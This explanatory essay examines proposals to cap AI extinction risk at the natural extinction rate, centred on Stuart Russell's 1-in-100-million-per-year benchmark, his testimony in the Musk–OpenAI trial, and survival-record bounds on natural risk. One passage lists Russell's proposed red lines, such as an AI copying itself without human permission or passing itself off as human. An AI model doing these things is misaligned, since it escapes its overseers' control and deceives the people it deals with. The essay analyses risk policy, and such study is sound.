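# Natural extinction rates as a ceiling on extinction risk from AI

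## The proposal and the arithmetic behind it

The natural extinction rate is the probability per year that the human species dies out from causes that would exist without human technology, such as asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and the explosions of nearby stars. The natural ceiling is a proposed rule that a technology may add no more extinction risk per year than this natural rate. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

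The rule would set a limit on acceptable extinction risk from AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit of this kind. He put it near 1 in 100 million per year in testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

The public debate has many estimates of the risk and few limits to compare them with. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post that drew over 110 million views on X. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a wave of alarm as people learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. These estimates don't specify how small the risk would have to become before building the technology was acceptable. Two people who both consider a 10% risk unacceptable may still disagree about 0.01%.

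Other industries set explicit limits on risk. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company adds safeguards. These thresholds stand in for risk without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, objecting that the company ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that tolerances eventually be expressed as probability multiplied by severity, and that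 regulators set them through democratic processes. The natural ceiling is a proposed number for such a limit.

A ceiling based on the natural extinction rate also differs from the comparisons that developers already make. Many of these comparisons measure marginal risk, the difference between the risk from a new system and some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If each release is only slightly riskier than the one before, the total risk can rise a lot even though every comparison looks harmless. A large part of the rule's appeal is that no company can change the natural rate by releasing a product.

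### Extinction rates and survival times

The standard model treats the extinction rate as constant. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, write the rate as μ, and the probability that humanity survives at least t years is then

e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from multiplying together the chances of surviving a long run of short intervals, each with the same small risk. The probability of extinction within one year is 1 − e^(−μ), which for small rates is almost exactly μ. Even at 1 in 10,000 per year the two differ by only about five in a billion, so it does no harm to treat them as the same number.

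Averaging over all possible dates of extinction gives an expected survival time of 1/μ, so a rate of 1 in a million per year means an expected survival of a million years. This average is a poor forecast because a minority of very long survivals pulls it up. The chance of lasting at least 1/μ years is e^(−1), or about 37%, and the chance of survival falls to 50% earlier, at roughly 0.69/μ years.

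A constant rate also means that a species' expected remaining time is the same after 200,000 years as on its first day. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues support this assumption by citing analyses of how long many different groups of organisms lasted, which a constant risk fits well. If the rate does vary, the same formula works with the average rate over the period in place of μ. This matters more for AI than for asteroids, because AI systems change from year to year and a single yearly figure can only be an average over those changes.

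The rates are easier to grasp as expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion, the U.S. Census Bureau's projection for July 2026 in *World Population Day* (2026).

| Extinction rate per year | Risk per century | Expected survival time | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 820,000 |
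| 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 8,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a million | 100 million years | 82 |

The physicist Adrian Kent used expected deaths to criticise other physicists' reassurances about a particle collider. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied their main bound on the chance of destroying the Earth, 2 in 100 million, by the six billion people then alive. The bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths, even though the probability sounds negligible on its own.

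Expected deaths per year can understate the case for a strict limit. The table shows a steady 8,200 deaths a year for an extinction risk of 1 in a million per year, but in almost every year nobody would die of extinction, and in one year everybody would. The measure also counts only people alive now. Kent regards risk aversion and the value of future lives as reasons to demand much smaller probabilities than expected deaths alone would justify.

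The same rate can also look small or large depending on whose risk one considers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) sets out the usual distinction between individual risk, one person's annual probability of death, and societal risk, the probability of events with many fatalities. Since extinction kills everyone, each person's annual chance of dying in it equals the extinction rate. A rate of 1 in a million per year is a minor hazard for one person. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death below that level as "broadly acceptable" for each year that a plant runs. For society, the same rate means a one in a million chance each year of losing everybody at once.

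### Matching the natural rate doubles the risk

Capping extinction risk from AI at the natural rate would still allow the total rate to double, because the rates of independent causes add. Suppose the natural rate μ is 1 in a million per year and AI adds the same amount. The total is then 2 in a million per year, and the chance of surviving t years falls from e^(−μt) to e^(−2μt). Expected survival time drops from a million years to 500,000, and the chance of humanity lasting a million years falls from 37% to under 14%. The risk per century rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000, and expected deaths rise from 8,200 to 16,400 a year.

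These proportions are the same whatever the natural rate is. If it is 1 in 100 million per year, the ceiling still allows the total risk to double, but the total is much smaller. A limit on each technology also doesn't limit their combined risk. Ten technologies, each exactly at the ceiling, would bring the total to eleven times the natural rate.

The halving of expected survival depends on the added risk lasting indefinitely. If AI added 1 in a million per year for one century and nothing afterwards, expected survival would fall by only about a hundred years out of the million. AI might also remove some natural risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that a superintelligent system with the right goals could devise protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But AI can't remove more natural risk than exists, so a technology that added the full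 ceiling and eliminated every natural hazard would leave the total unchanged.

### Bounds, estimates and units

Much of the confusion about natural risk comes from treating an upper bound as an estimate. An upper bound is a value that the true rate is very probably below. Kent explains that such bounds arise when people have not observed something they would have expected to observe if the risk were larger than a certain value. That rules out the larger values but doesn't show which of the smaller ones is correct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer from the survival of the genus *Homo* that the natural rate is likely below 1 in 870,000 per year. Their result is consistent with a true rate of one in a billion per year, so it is not a prediction of an extinction every 870,000 years.

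Treating the upper bound as the natural rate makes the ceiling too lenient. Suppose the true natural rate is 1 in 100 million per year and the upper bound is 1 in a million. A regulator who set the ceiling at the bound would let a technology add extinction risk at a hundred times the natural rate while believing that it only matched nature. A cautious regulator would compare an upper bound on the technology's risk with a figure that the natural rate is probably above, but the survival record does not provide such a figure.

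Confusing units causes equally large errors. For a plane in continuous flight, aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour allows almost nine times as much risk per year as a limit of 1 in a million per year, though it sounds far stricter. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* converts the aviation limit to one catastrophic event per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

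Readers can easily mistake a per-century estimate of natural extinction risk for a yearly one. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about his book *The Precipice*, which gives his personal estimates for a range of threats. Ord puts the total for all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 per century. McAleese converts this to 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, per year. Treating Ord's figure as yearly would mean using the top row of the table instead of the middle one and setting the ceiling a hundred times too high, at 820,000 expected deaths a year instead of 8,200.

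The slip is easier to make because Ord also co-authored the survival-record paper, whose most conservative bound, 1 in 14,000 per year, looks close to his estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century. Over a century, that bound allows a risk of about 1 in 140, roughly seventy times his estimate.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his figures were subjective and meant to convey orders of magnitude. They cover existential catastrophe, which includes an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so his total for natural risk is, if anything, high as an estimate of extinction alone. In the same set of estimates, he puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the century, a thousand times the natural total.

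A yearly limit is also an awkward fit for AI because some of the risk may come from a single event, which has no natural yearly rate. McAleese distinguishes risks that build up over time, such as the risk from asteroids, from risks that come with one event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent system. If that event carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, it equals a century of natural risk at 1 in a million per year, or one year at 1 in 10,000. Somebody has to decide how many years' worth of allowance one event may use up, and the rule does not set that number.

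The ceiling in the bottom row of the table is ten thousand times lower than the ceiling in the top row. Until its supporters can say what the natural rate is, the rule forbids little in particular. Even a precise number would leave open the harder question of why a rate that asteroids, volcanoes and stars happen to produce should bind anyone deciding whether to build something.

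## Stuart Russell's asteroid benchmark for AI

Russell gave the clearest statement of the natural ceiling for AI as an expert witness in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded the AI company OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, was suing it over its conversion into a for-profit business. Russell testified on Musk's side on 2 December 2025, before the trial. He was asked whether any scientifically reliable method could put a percentage on the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas. According to PC Gamer, Russell replied that people need confidence that the risk is "comparable or better than the background risk" from asteroids "and so on". He thought the human race would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

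This reply sets a limit but doesn't estimate the actual risk. Russell had little faith in the published estimates. He said he didn't know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25% came from, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess. He said several leading researchers and company heads had given estimates in the same range. He added that a reliable figure is hard to produce, partly because nobody understands how these systems work.

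Russell's argument holds even if the experts' guesses are badly wrong. If the true risk is a thousandth of Acemoglu's figure, or 1 in 4,000, spread evenly over a century, the yearly risk is 1 in 400,000, which is still 250 times the limit. Russell claims only that the experts have given no reason to think the risk is anywhere near 1 in 100 million a year. Dismissing all the estimates as guesswork does not answer him, because showing that the risk is below such a low limit requires a positive argument that it is tiny.

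Two days later, Russell said on a podcast that developers were responsible for making that argument. According to the episode summary for The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a superintelligent system would need a mathematical proof that its extinction risk is below 1 in 100 million per year. The companies don't attempt such a calculation, and Russell contrasted their guesses with the analysis done for nuclear safety.

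The demand for proof makes the rule much stricter than the number alone. A developer with a perfectly safe system would still fail if it couldn't prove the system was safe. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world, and a proof can't support a figure of 1 in 100 million if one of its assumptions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. The rule would in effect ban any system powerful enough to threaten extinction if engineers trained it without fully understanding the result.

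Russell doesn't intend a permanent ban. He told the podcast's host that he would not press a button to stop all AI progress, because there is still a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. He believes developers can build superintelligent AI safely, but by a different and harder technical path than the industry is following.

Russell has also not specified whether the 1 in 100 million limit applies to each AI system or to all AI together. His testimony was about what the human race would accept, which suggests a limit on the total risk. A proof about a particular system suggests a limit on each one, in which case the combined risk could grow with the number of systems.

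### The route through nuclear reactors

Russell reached the same figure in another interview that month without mentioning asteroids. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, the journalist Damian Whitworth quotes him as starting from nuclear power. Russell reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a reactor meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction, which is far worse, has to be 10 to 100 times lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

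Russell also compared AI to nuclear reactors on the podcast, but he started from a different number. Summify's *An AI Expert Warning*, an automated summary of the episode, lists an acceptable meltdown rate of 1 in a million per year. It also lists a natural extinction rate, which is not in the quoted testimony or the newspaper interview.

| Occasion, December 2025 | Acceptable rate of reactor meltdown | Natural extinction rate | Limit for AI |
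|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial testimony | – | asteroids "and so on", no separate figure | about 1 in 100 million |
| Podcast | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million to 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Newspaper interview | 1 in 10 million | – | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Russell's limit for AI is nearly the same on all three occasions, while the meltdown rate changes by a factor of ten. He was speaking from memory and in round numbers, so a slip of that size is understandable, but it weakens the impression that two independent calculations confirm each other. To reach 1 in 100 million, he has to tighten the limit by a factor of 100 from the podcast's meltdown rate, but only by a factor of 10 from the newspaper's.

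If the podcast figures are right and the natural rate is between 1 in 500 million and 1 in a billion, an AI risk of 1 in 100 million is five to ten times higher than the natural rate and fails the test of being comparable to the background or better. Adding it would multiply humanity's total extinction rate by between 6 and 11, whereas an AI risk no higher than the natural rate would at most double it.

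The asteroid and reactor limits rest on different reasons, so one can change without the other. If astronomers discovered that extinction-sized impacts were ten times rarer than they had thought, the asteroid limit would fall to a tenth of its present value. If nuclear regulators decided to tolerate a meltdown rate of 1 in 100,000, the reactor limit would become an extinction risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per year.

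The clear advantage of the reactor argument is that people choose to run reactors. The accident rate they tolerate reflects a decision about a technology with benefits, whereas nobody chose the rate at which asteroids hit the Earth. But the reactor argument doesn't use the natural extinction rate, so anyone who accepts it doesn't need the natural ceiling.

The weak point of the reactor argument is the step from meltdown to extinction. Russell gives no method for choosing a factor of 10 to 100. The most obvious method, which is to make expected deaths per year equal for both hazards, gives a far larger factor. With 8.2 billion people alive, a factor of 100 is right only if a meltdown would kill 82 million people, and a factor of 10 only if it would kill 820 million. If a very bad meltdown killed 10,000 people, the limit on extinction risk would be about 1 in 8 trillion per year. The reactor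 argument therefore supports a limit at least as strict as Russell's, but not the specific figure of 1 in 100 million.

Russell told Whitworth that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Given his range of limits, both figures imply a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 10% over a century.

### From one in 100 million to zero

In January 2026 Russell suggested a stricter standard to the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026). He said that regulation is effective only if complying with it necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level would presumably be zero.

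His interviewer objected that societies accept a risk above zero from weapons that could destroy whole nations. Russell conceded this but replied that people often exaggerate the risk of outright extinction from such weapons, and that states go to enormous lengths to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands. With AI, he said, the effort goes into making it available as quickly and widely as possible.

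A limit of zero would make the asteroid comparison unnecessary. It would also be impossible to meet, because no engineer can show that a complex system has no chance of causing a given outcome. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, a regulator could at least approve one design and reject another. The word "presumably" and the informal setting of a newspaper conversation make it unlikely that Russell was withdrawing his number. He had mixed absolute and numerical language before. In the Whitworth interview, he compared advanced AI to a plane that takes off with the whole world aboard and never lands, and said people should not board it unless they are "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job.

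Russell also told Handelsblatt that he would set behavioural red lines for systems whose possible harms are too varied to list. These are specific things that no AI system may ever do. His examples are copying itself without human permission, passing itself off as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Inspectors could look for violations much more easily than they could measure an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million. But a system might respect every red line and still endanger humanity in a way that nobody had thought to prohibit. By Russell's standard for effective regulation, someone would have to show that obeying the red lines keeps the overall risk below the limit.

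At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell made the case without giving a number. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, quotes him as calling it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives. He had made a similar complaint to Whitworth, asking what gives developers the right to risk human extinction "without asking us".

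This complaint about consent is separate from both calculations, because it would apply even to a company that imposed a one-in-a-billion risk without asking anybody. In his testimony, Russell linked consent to the level of risk by describing 1 in 100 million as a level that the human race would accept. He cited no survey or vote in the quoted passages, so the figure is his judgement of what people would agree to if asked.

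Governments would have to impose the limit, because Russell doesn't expect any company to adopt it alone. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says that if a chief executive refused to release a new system until researchers had worked out how to control it, investors would fire that executive and the race would continue. Whitworth reports that the head of one leading company expects effective regulation only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

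### The benchmark in court

OpenAI tried to keep Russell out of the trial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the company called him a "prominent AI doomer" in its motion and dismissed his views as "speculative" and "alarmist". Its lawyers also argued that fears of a race at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case.

Being speculative is a stronger objection to forecasts of extinction than to a limit on the risk. Regulators can decide how often they will tolerate a plane crash before anyone has worked out how often a new plane will crash. Russell himself treats the forecasts as guesses. But a jury can't do much with a limit without some idea of the risk to compare with it, and Russell had said that a reliable number was very hard to give.

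The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed in connection with the dispute, accused the company of a double standard. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same statement as Russell, calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. His signature makes it awkward for OpenAI to call the subject alarmist, but it doesn't support any particular limit, since a person can regard a risk as a global priority without having a view on whether 1 in a million per year would be acceptable.

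The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled on 30 April 2026 that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe scenarios in front of the jury. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), her main reason was relevance, since the legal claims concerned the breach of a charitable trust and she did not want a dispute about AI safety to sidetrack the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, protested that the jury should hear about risks that scientists accept. She answered that Russell could testify to the risks she had "found credible", which suggests that she also had some doubt about the extinction scenarios. She added that a federal court might one day hold a trial about the harm AI does to humanity, but that this case was not about that.

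Russell testified the following week. He was the only expert witness to testify directly about AI technology, according to PoweredByAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026). He discussed discrimination by algorithms, chatbots that reinforce delusions, and large-scale job losses. TechYes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026) records that opposing counsel also objected to some of this testimony as speculative. Russell also described the pressure that makes it look dangerous for any company or country to slow down. According to SecurityWeek, he sees this "winner take all" struggle as itself a threat to humanity.

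Gonzalez Rogers ruled on what a jury could hear about a company's nonprofit status. She did not consider whether 1 in 100 million is a reasonable limit, so the exclusion is not evidence for or against the figure.

### Stricter than most versions of the natural rate

Russell's principle that AI should be no more dangerous than nature could also support a far looser limit than his. Russell's limit is 100 times stricter than a ceiling set at Ord's total for natural risks, about 1 in a million per year, and 10,000 times stricter than a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year, which is close to the most conservative bound from the survival record.

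Much of the gap comes from counting different hazards. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone is about 1 in a million per century, or 1 in 100 million per year, which matches Russell's figure. His total for all natural risks is a hundred times higher, mainly because he considers supervolcanoes much more dangerous than asteroids. If the "and so on" in Russell's testimony includes supervolcanoes, and Ord is right about them, the background rate is about 1 in a million per year and Russell's limit is a hundred times stricter than his own principle requires.

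This difference could decide whether a regulator approved a system. If a developer proved that its AI added an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million per year, that risk would be ten times Russell's limit but only one-tenth of a ceiling set at Ord's total for natural risks.

Forecasters also compare AI with asteroids, but they do it to estimate the risk from AI. Freitas-Groff (2023) includes extinction by asteroid among the reference classes for AI risk, which are groups of comparable events used to judge how likely something is. In a forecast of this kind, a low asteroid rate is a reason to think that the risk from AI may be low. Russell uses the same rate to show how small the risk has to be before anyone may take it. A reader who confuses the two uses could mistake the rarity of asteroid impacts for evidence that AI already meets Russell's limit.

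Russell's yearly figure also fits poorly with his analogy of a plane that never lands, which is closer to a one-off risk. If switching on the first superintelligent system carried a 1 in a million risk of extinction, that single act would carry as much risk as his figure allows over a hundred years.

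## What human survival so far says about the natural rate

Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million matches one estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets alone. Adding up the risks from a list of hazards gives too low a natural rate if the list leaves something out, and nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from how long humans have survived. No natural cause, including those nobody has thought of, has wiped out the species in that time, which limits how high the total rate can plausibly be.

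The argument assumes that people today face natural risks no greater than their ancestors did. Modern technology, a population of billions and a worldwide range may have reduced some of these risks, in which case the true rate is even lower and the bound still holds. The assumption fails for natural hazards that modern life makes worse, such as a disease that could once have killed off only a local population but can now spread by air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk by more than 14 on their loosest bound, or 870 on their tightest. Most of that risk would then come from human activity.

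### From survival time to a bound

The chance of surviving t years at a constant extinction rate, e^(−μt), also measures how well each possible rate predicts humanity's survival so far. Statisticians call this the likelihood, L. A rate of zero predicts survival with certainty, so its likelihood is 1, and higher rates have lower likelihoods. Solving L = e^(−μt) for the rate gives

μ = −ln(L)/t

where ln is the natural logarithm. To get a bound, one picks a likelihood so low that any rate predicting survival that badly seems untenable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare every rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million per year. The baseline's own likelihood over 200,000 years is 0.998, so comparing with it is almost the same as comparing with zero.

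Their most conservative bound uses 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* and a relative likelihood of one in a million. The natural logarithm of one in a million is −13.8, and 13.8 divided by 200,000 is 6.9 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 14,000 per year. Their tightest bound uses two million years of the genus *Homo* and a relative likelihood of one in ten. The natural logarithm of one in ten is −2.3, and 2.3 divided by 2,000,000 is 1.2 × 10^−6, or about 1 in 870,000 per year.

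| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound at relative likelihood 1 in 10 | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 434,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

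The loosest and tightest bounds in the table differ by a factor of 60. A factor of ten comes from the starting date, since a record ten times longer gives a bound ten times lower. The remaining factor of six comes from the relative likelihood. The bound depends on the logarithm of that likelihood, so lowering it from one in ten to one in a million raises the bound only sixfold.

A relative likelihood of one in ten means that the evidence favours the baseline by ten to one. It does not mean that the true rate has a 10% probability of being that high, because that probability also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Somebody who began with even odds between 1 in 87,000 and the baseline would give the higher rate a probability of about 9%, while somebody who began ten to one in favour of the higher rate would end up undecided. Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*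 that the bound is therefore not a full Bayesian analysis. At a relative likelihood of one in a million, though, only somebody with an extreme prior belief in a high rate would still favour it, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the 1 in 14,000 bound as nearly certain.

Human survival sets no lower limit on the natural extinction rate. The likelihood of surviving two million years is 0.82 at an annual rate of 1 in 10 million and 0.998 at 1 in a billion, so the record hardly favours one rate over the other.

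### Where the record should start

The starting date depends partly on how fossils are classified. The Moroccan fossils are over 100,000 years older than the Ethiopian ones, but they may have a more primitive braincase, so it is debatable whether they belong to the same anatomically modern group. New finds can reopen the question. Science News' *An ancient Chinese skull might change how we see our human roots* describes the reconstruction of a skull about a million years old that suggests a surprising link to *Homo sapiens*. A record of a million years would lower the species' bound to 1 in 434,000 at a relative likelihood of one in ten. In *The problem skulls from Yunxian*, the anthropologist John Hawks disagrees with this reading of the skull. He calls the headlines about an earlier origin of modern humans nonsense and criticizes the research for not relating the anatomy to earlier DNA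 results.

A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several human species have died out in the past two million years. The genus's long record is good evidence about catastrophes that would have killed every human species at once, but weaker evidence about the extinction rate of a single species such as *Homo sapiens*.

The survival record also can't be extended back indefinitely. Every living species has ancestors going back to the first life, nearly four billion years ago. Putting four billion years into the formula gives a bound of 1 in 1.7 billion per year, but it would give the same figure for any living species, such as a mouse or an oak, however fragile that species was.

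### The observation selection effect

Only a species that has survived can examine its own record. If humans needed ten million years without an asteroid impact to evolve, they would find ten million years without one in their past, whatever the true impact rate was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this observation selection effect leads people to systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur.

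Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound against this objection. They assumed that a new species must reach "observerhood", the ability to gather reliable data on its own past and analyse them, and they counted only histories in which it did so before dying out. They modelled the wait for observerhood in four ways:

- a single step with the same chance every year, as if language arose from one lucky mutation
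- a single step that becomes more likely with time, as if growing populations sped up cultural change
- several steps that must happen in order
- a fixed number of years, with no element of chance

If observers arise in a single step with a constant yearly chance, the distortion is greatest when that chance is extremely small. The likelihood then becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt), in which the extra factor, 1 + μt, has much less effect than the exponential. The bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens to 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. The same formula would loosen the tightest bound from 1 in 870,000 to about 1 in 514,000.

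The effect is small because a high extinction rate would leave survivors with short histories. Suppose the rate is 1 in 1,000 per year and observers normally take a million years to appear. Nearly every species would die out first, and the few that produced observers would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, which would be very surprising even among the survivors.

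A rising chance or a short series of steps gives much the same result. With two steps, the typical survivor would have a history of about 2,000 years. The bound fails only if early observers are almost impossible. For a history of about 200,000 years to be unsurprising at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the multi-step model needs 16 steps. The chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years is then below one in a trillion.

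The possibility that observers usually take a very long time to evolve is worth taking seriously. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* found that the fossil record can rule out very fast average times for the major steps in evolution but not very slow ones, because even an astronomically rare step must have happened in the past of any species that needed it to evolve. This is a reason to prefer the slightly looser bounds of 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 51,000.

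A fixed waiting time τ weakens the bound much more. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If observers always take 100,000 years to appear, half of the 200,000-year record remains and the strictest standard gives a bound of about 1 in 7,000 per year. If they always take 200,000 years, every extinction rate makes the evidence equally likely, so there is no bound.

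Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that observers take a fixed time to appear. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species has a chance of e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, of lasting 200,000 years. (Their paper prints 1 in 200 million, but the argument works with either number.) Anyone who accepts that humans survived by such luck has little reason to deny that observers might, with similar luck, have arrived early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite archaeological evidence that human development did not follow a timetable. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of art and advanced tools in Africa go back as far as 164,000 years. Because this evidence is about art and toolmaking rather than science, it makes a fixed time unlikely but does not rule it out.

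### Whether the bound needs correcting at all

Thomas rejects the whole correction, including the version for a fixed time. He imagines a Martian who would exist whether or not humans had survived. When she learns that a species on Earth is 200,000 years old, she can treat this as evidence of a low extinction rate. A human who knows the same facts differs from her only in knowing that he is the human. This has no bearing on the extinction rate, so he should reach the same conclusion.

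He objects that the four models assume humans survived long enough to become observers, although that survival is itself evidence of a low rate. When all the evidence is included, the likelihood is the original one, e^(−μt), multiplied by the chance that a species that survives 200,000 years becomes an observer in that time. That chance doesn't depend on μ, so it cancels when comparing two rates. The original bounds then hold even if becoming an observer takes exactly 200,000 years.

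Thomas makes a similar reply to an example from Ćirković and colleagues. In the example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors will find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 past periods, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency they observe. Thomas agrees with the arithmetic but not with the suggestion that survivors should multiply their observed frequency by 5.5. A long run of survival would be extraordinarily unlikely if eruptions were that common, and this lowers the estimate back to the observed frequency.

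The disagreement is about what people may infer from their own existence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that combines the probability that a particular observer exists with the probability of being that observer among all the others. Applying it to life in the universe, they conclude that a person can infer little more from existing than that at least one observer was likely to arise somewhere. They do not apply the method to extinction rates. If it carries over, a universe with enough planets would contain some surviving observers even at a high extinction rate, so surviving long enough to become observers would be only weak evidence of safety. That would restore the correction that Thomas wants to remove.

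The dispute matters for the bound on human extinction mainly if one believes the waiting time is nearly fixed. Under the constant-chance model, the correction is always less than a factor of two. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks the effect can be much larger for catastrophes that would sterilise the planet. He estimates that in most plausible cases the effect shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years.

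### Other species and mass extinctions

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the bound against records of other species, which are less open to selection effects because a mammal that died out millions of years ago has little bearing on whether humans exist to study it. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly chance of 1 in 560,000 for each species. Another fossil estimate is 1 in 2.5 million. Estimates from genetic family trees are lower, at about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 5 million for primates and 1 in 43 million for mammals as a whole, although other researchers have criticised the method.

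All these rates are far below 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000, but the highest is above the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a similar background rate for vertebrates, two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year. The comparison therefore supports the bounds from *Homo sapiens* alone much better than it supports the bound from the whole genus. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, though large bodies and long generations sometimes go with higher risk.

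Extinction rates for other human species and their close relatives are near the tightest bound. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in it. If the extinction rate is constant, the corrected median implies a rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per year. Our own ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, so even this rate may include extinctions that don't count as natural.

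Mass extinctions are much rarer, with five major ones in 541 million years, or 18 counting smaller ones, which is about one every 30 million years. Even if all 18 would have killed every human, they would add only 1 in 30 million per year to the natural rate. Known frequencies of asteroid impacts, very large eruptions and stellar explosions also fit the bound if one excludes smaller supereruptions, which may be unlikely to cause human extinction.

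Many species die out one at a time, through competition with other species or slow changes in their environment. Eight billion people spread across every continent are much less exposed to these causes than a mammal confined to one region. If only global catastrophes can still threaten humanity, its natural extinction rate, and therefore the ceiling, may be closer to the frequency of mass extinctions (1 in 30 million) than to the rate for a typical mammal (1 in 560,000).

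Fossils also bear on the assumption of a constant extinction rate, because older genera of marine animals survive extinction events more often than younger ones. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* that fragile genera die out early, so the old ones that remain are mostly robust, even if no lineage becomes more robust with age. On this account, each lineage can have its own constant rate, but an average across many lineages may overstate the risk to one that has already lasted a long time.

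### A possible near-extinction

A species that has survived for two million years may still have come close to dying out. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new method, FitCoal, and concluded that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals roughly 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for 117,000 years.

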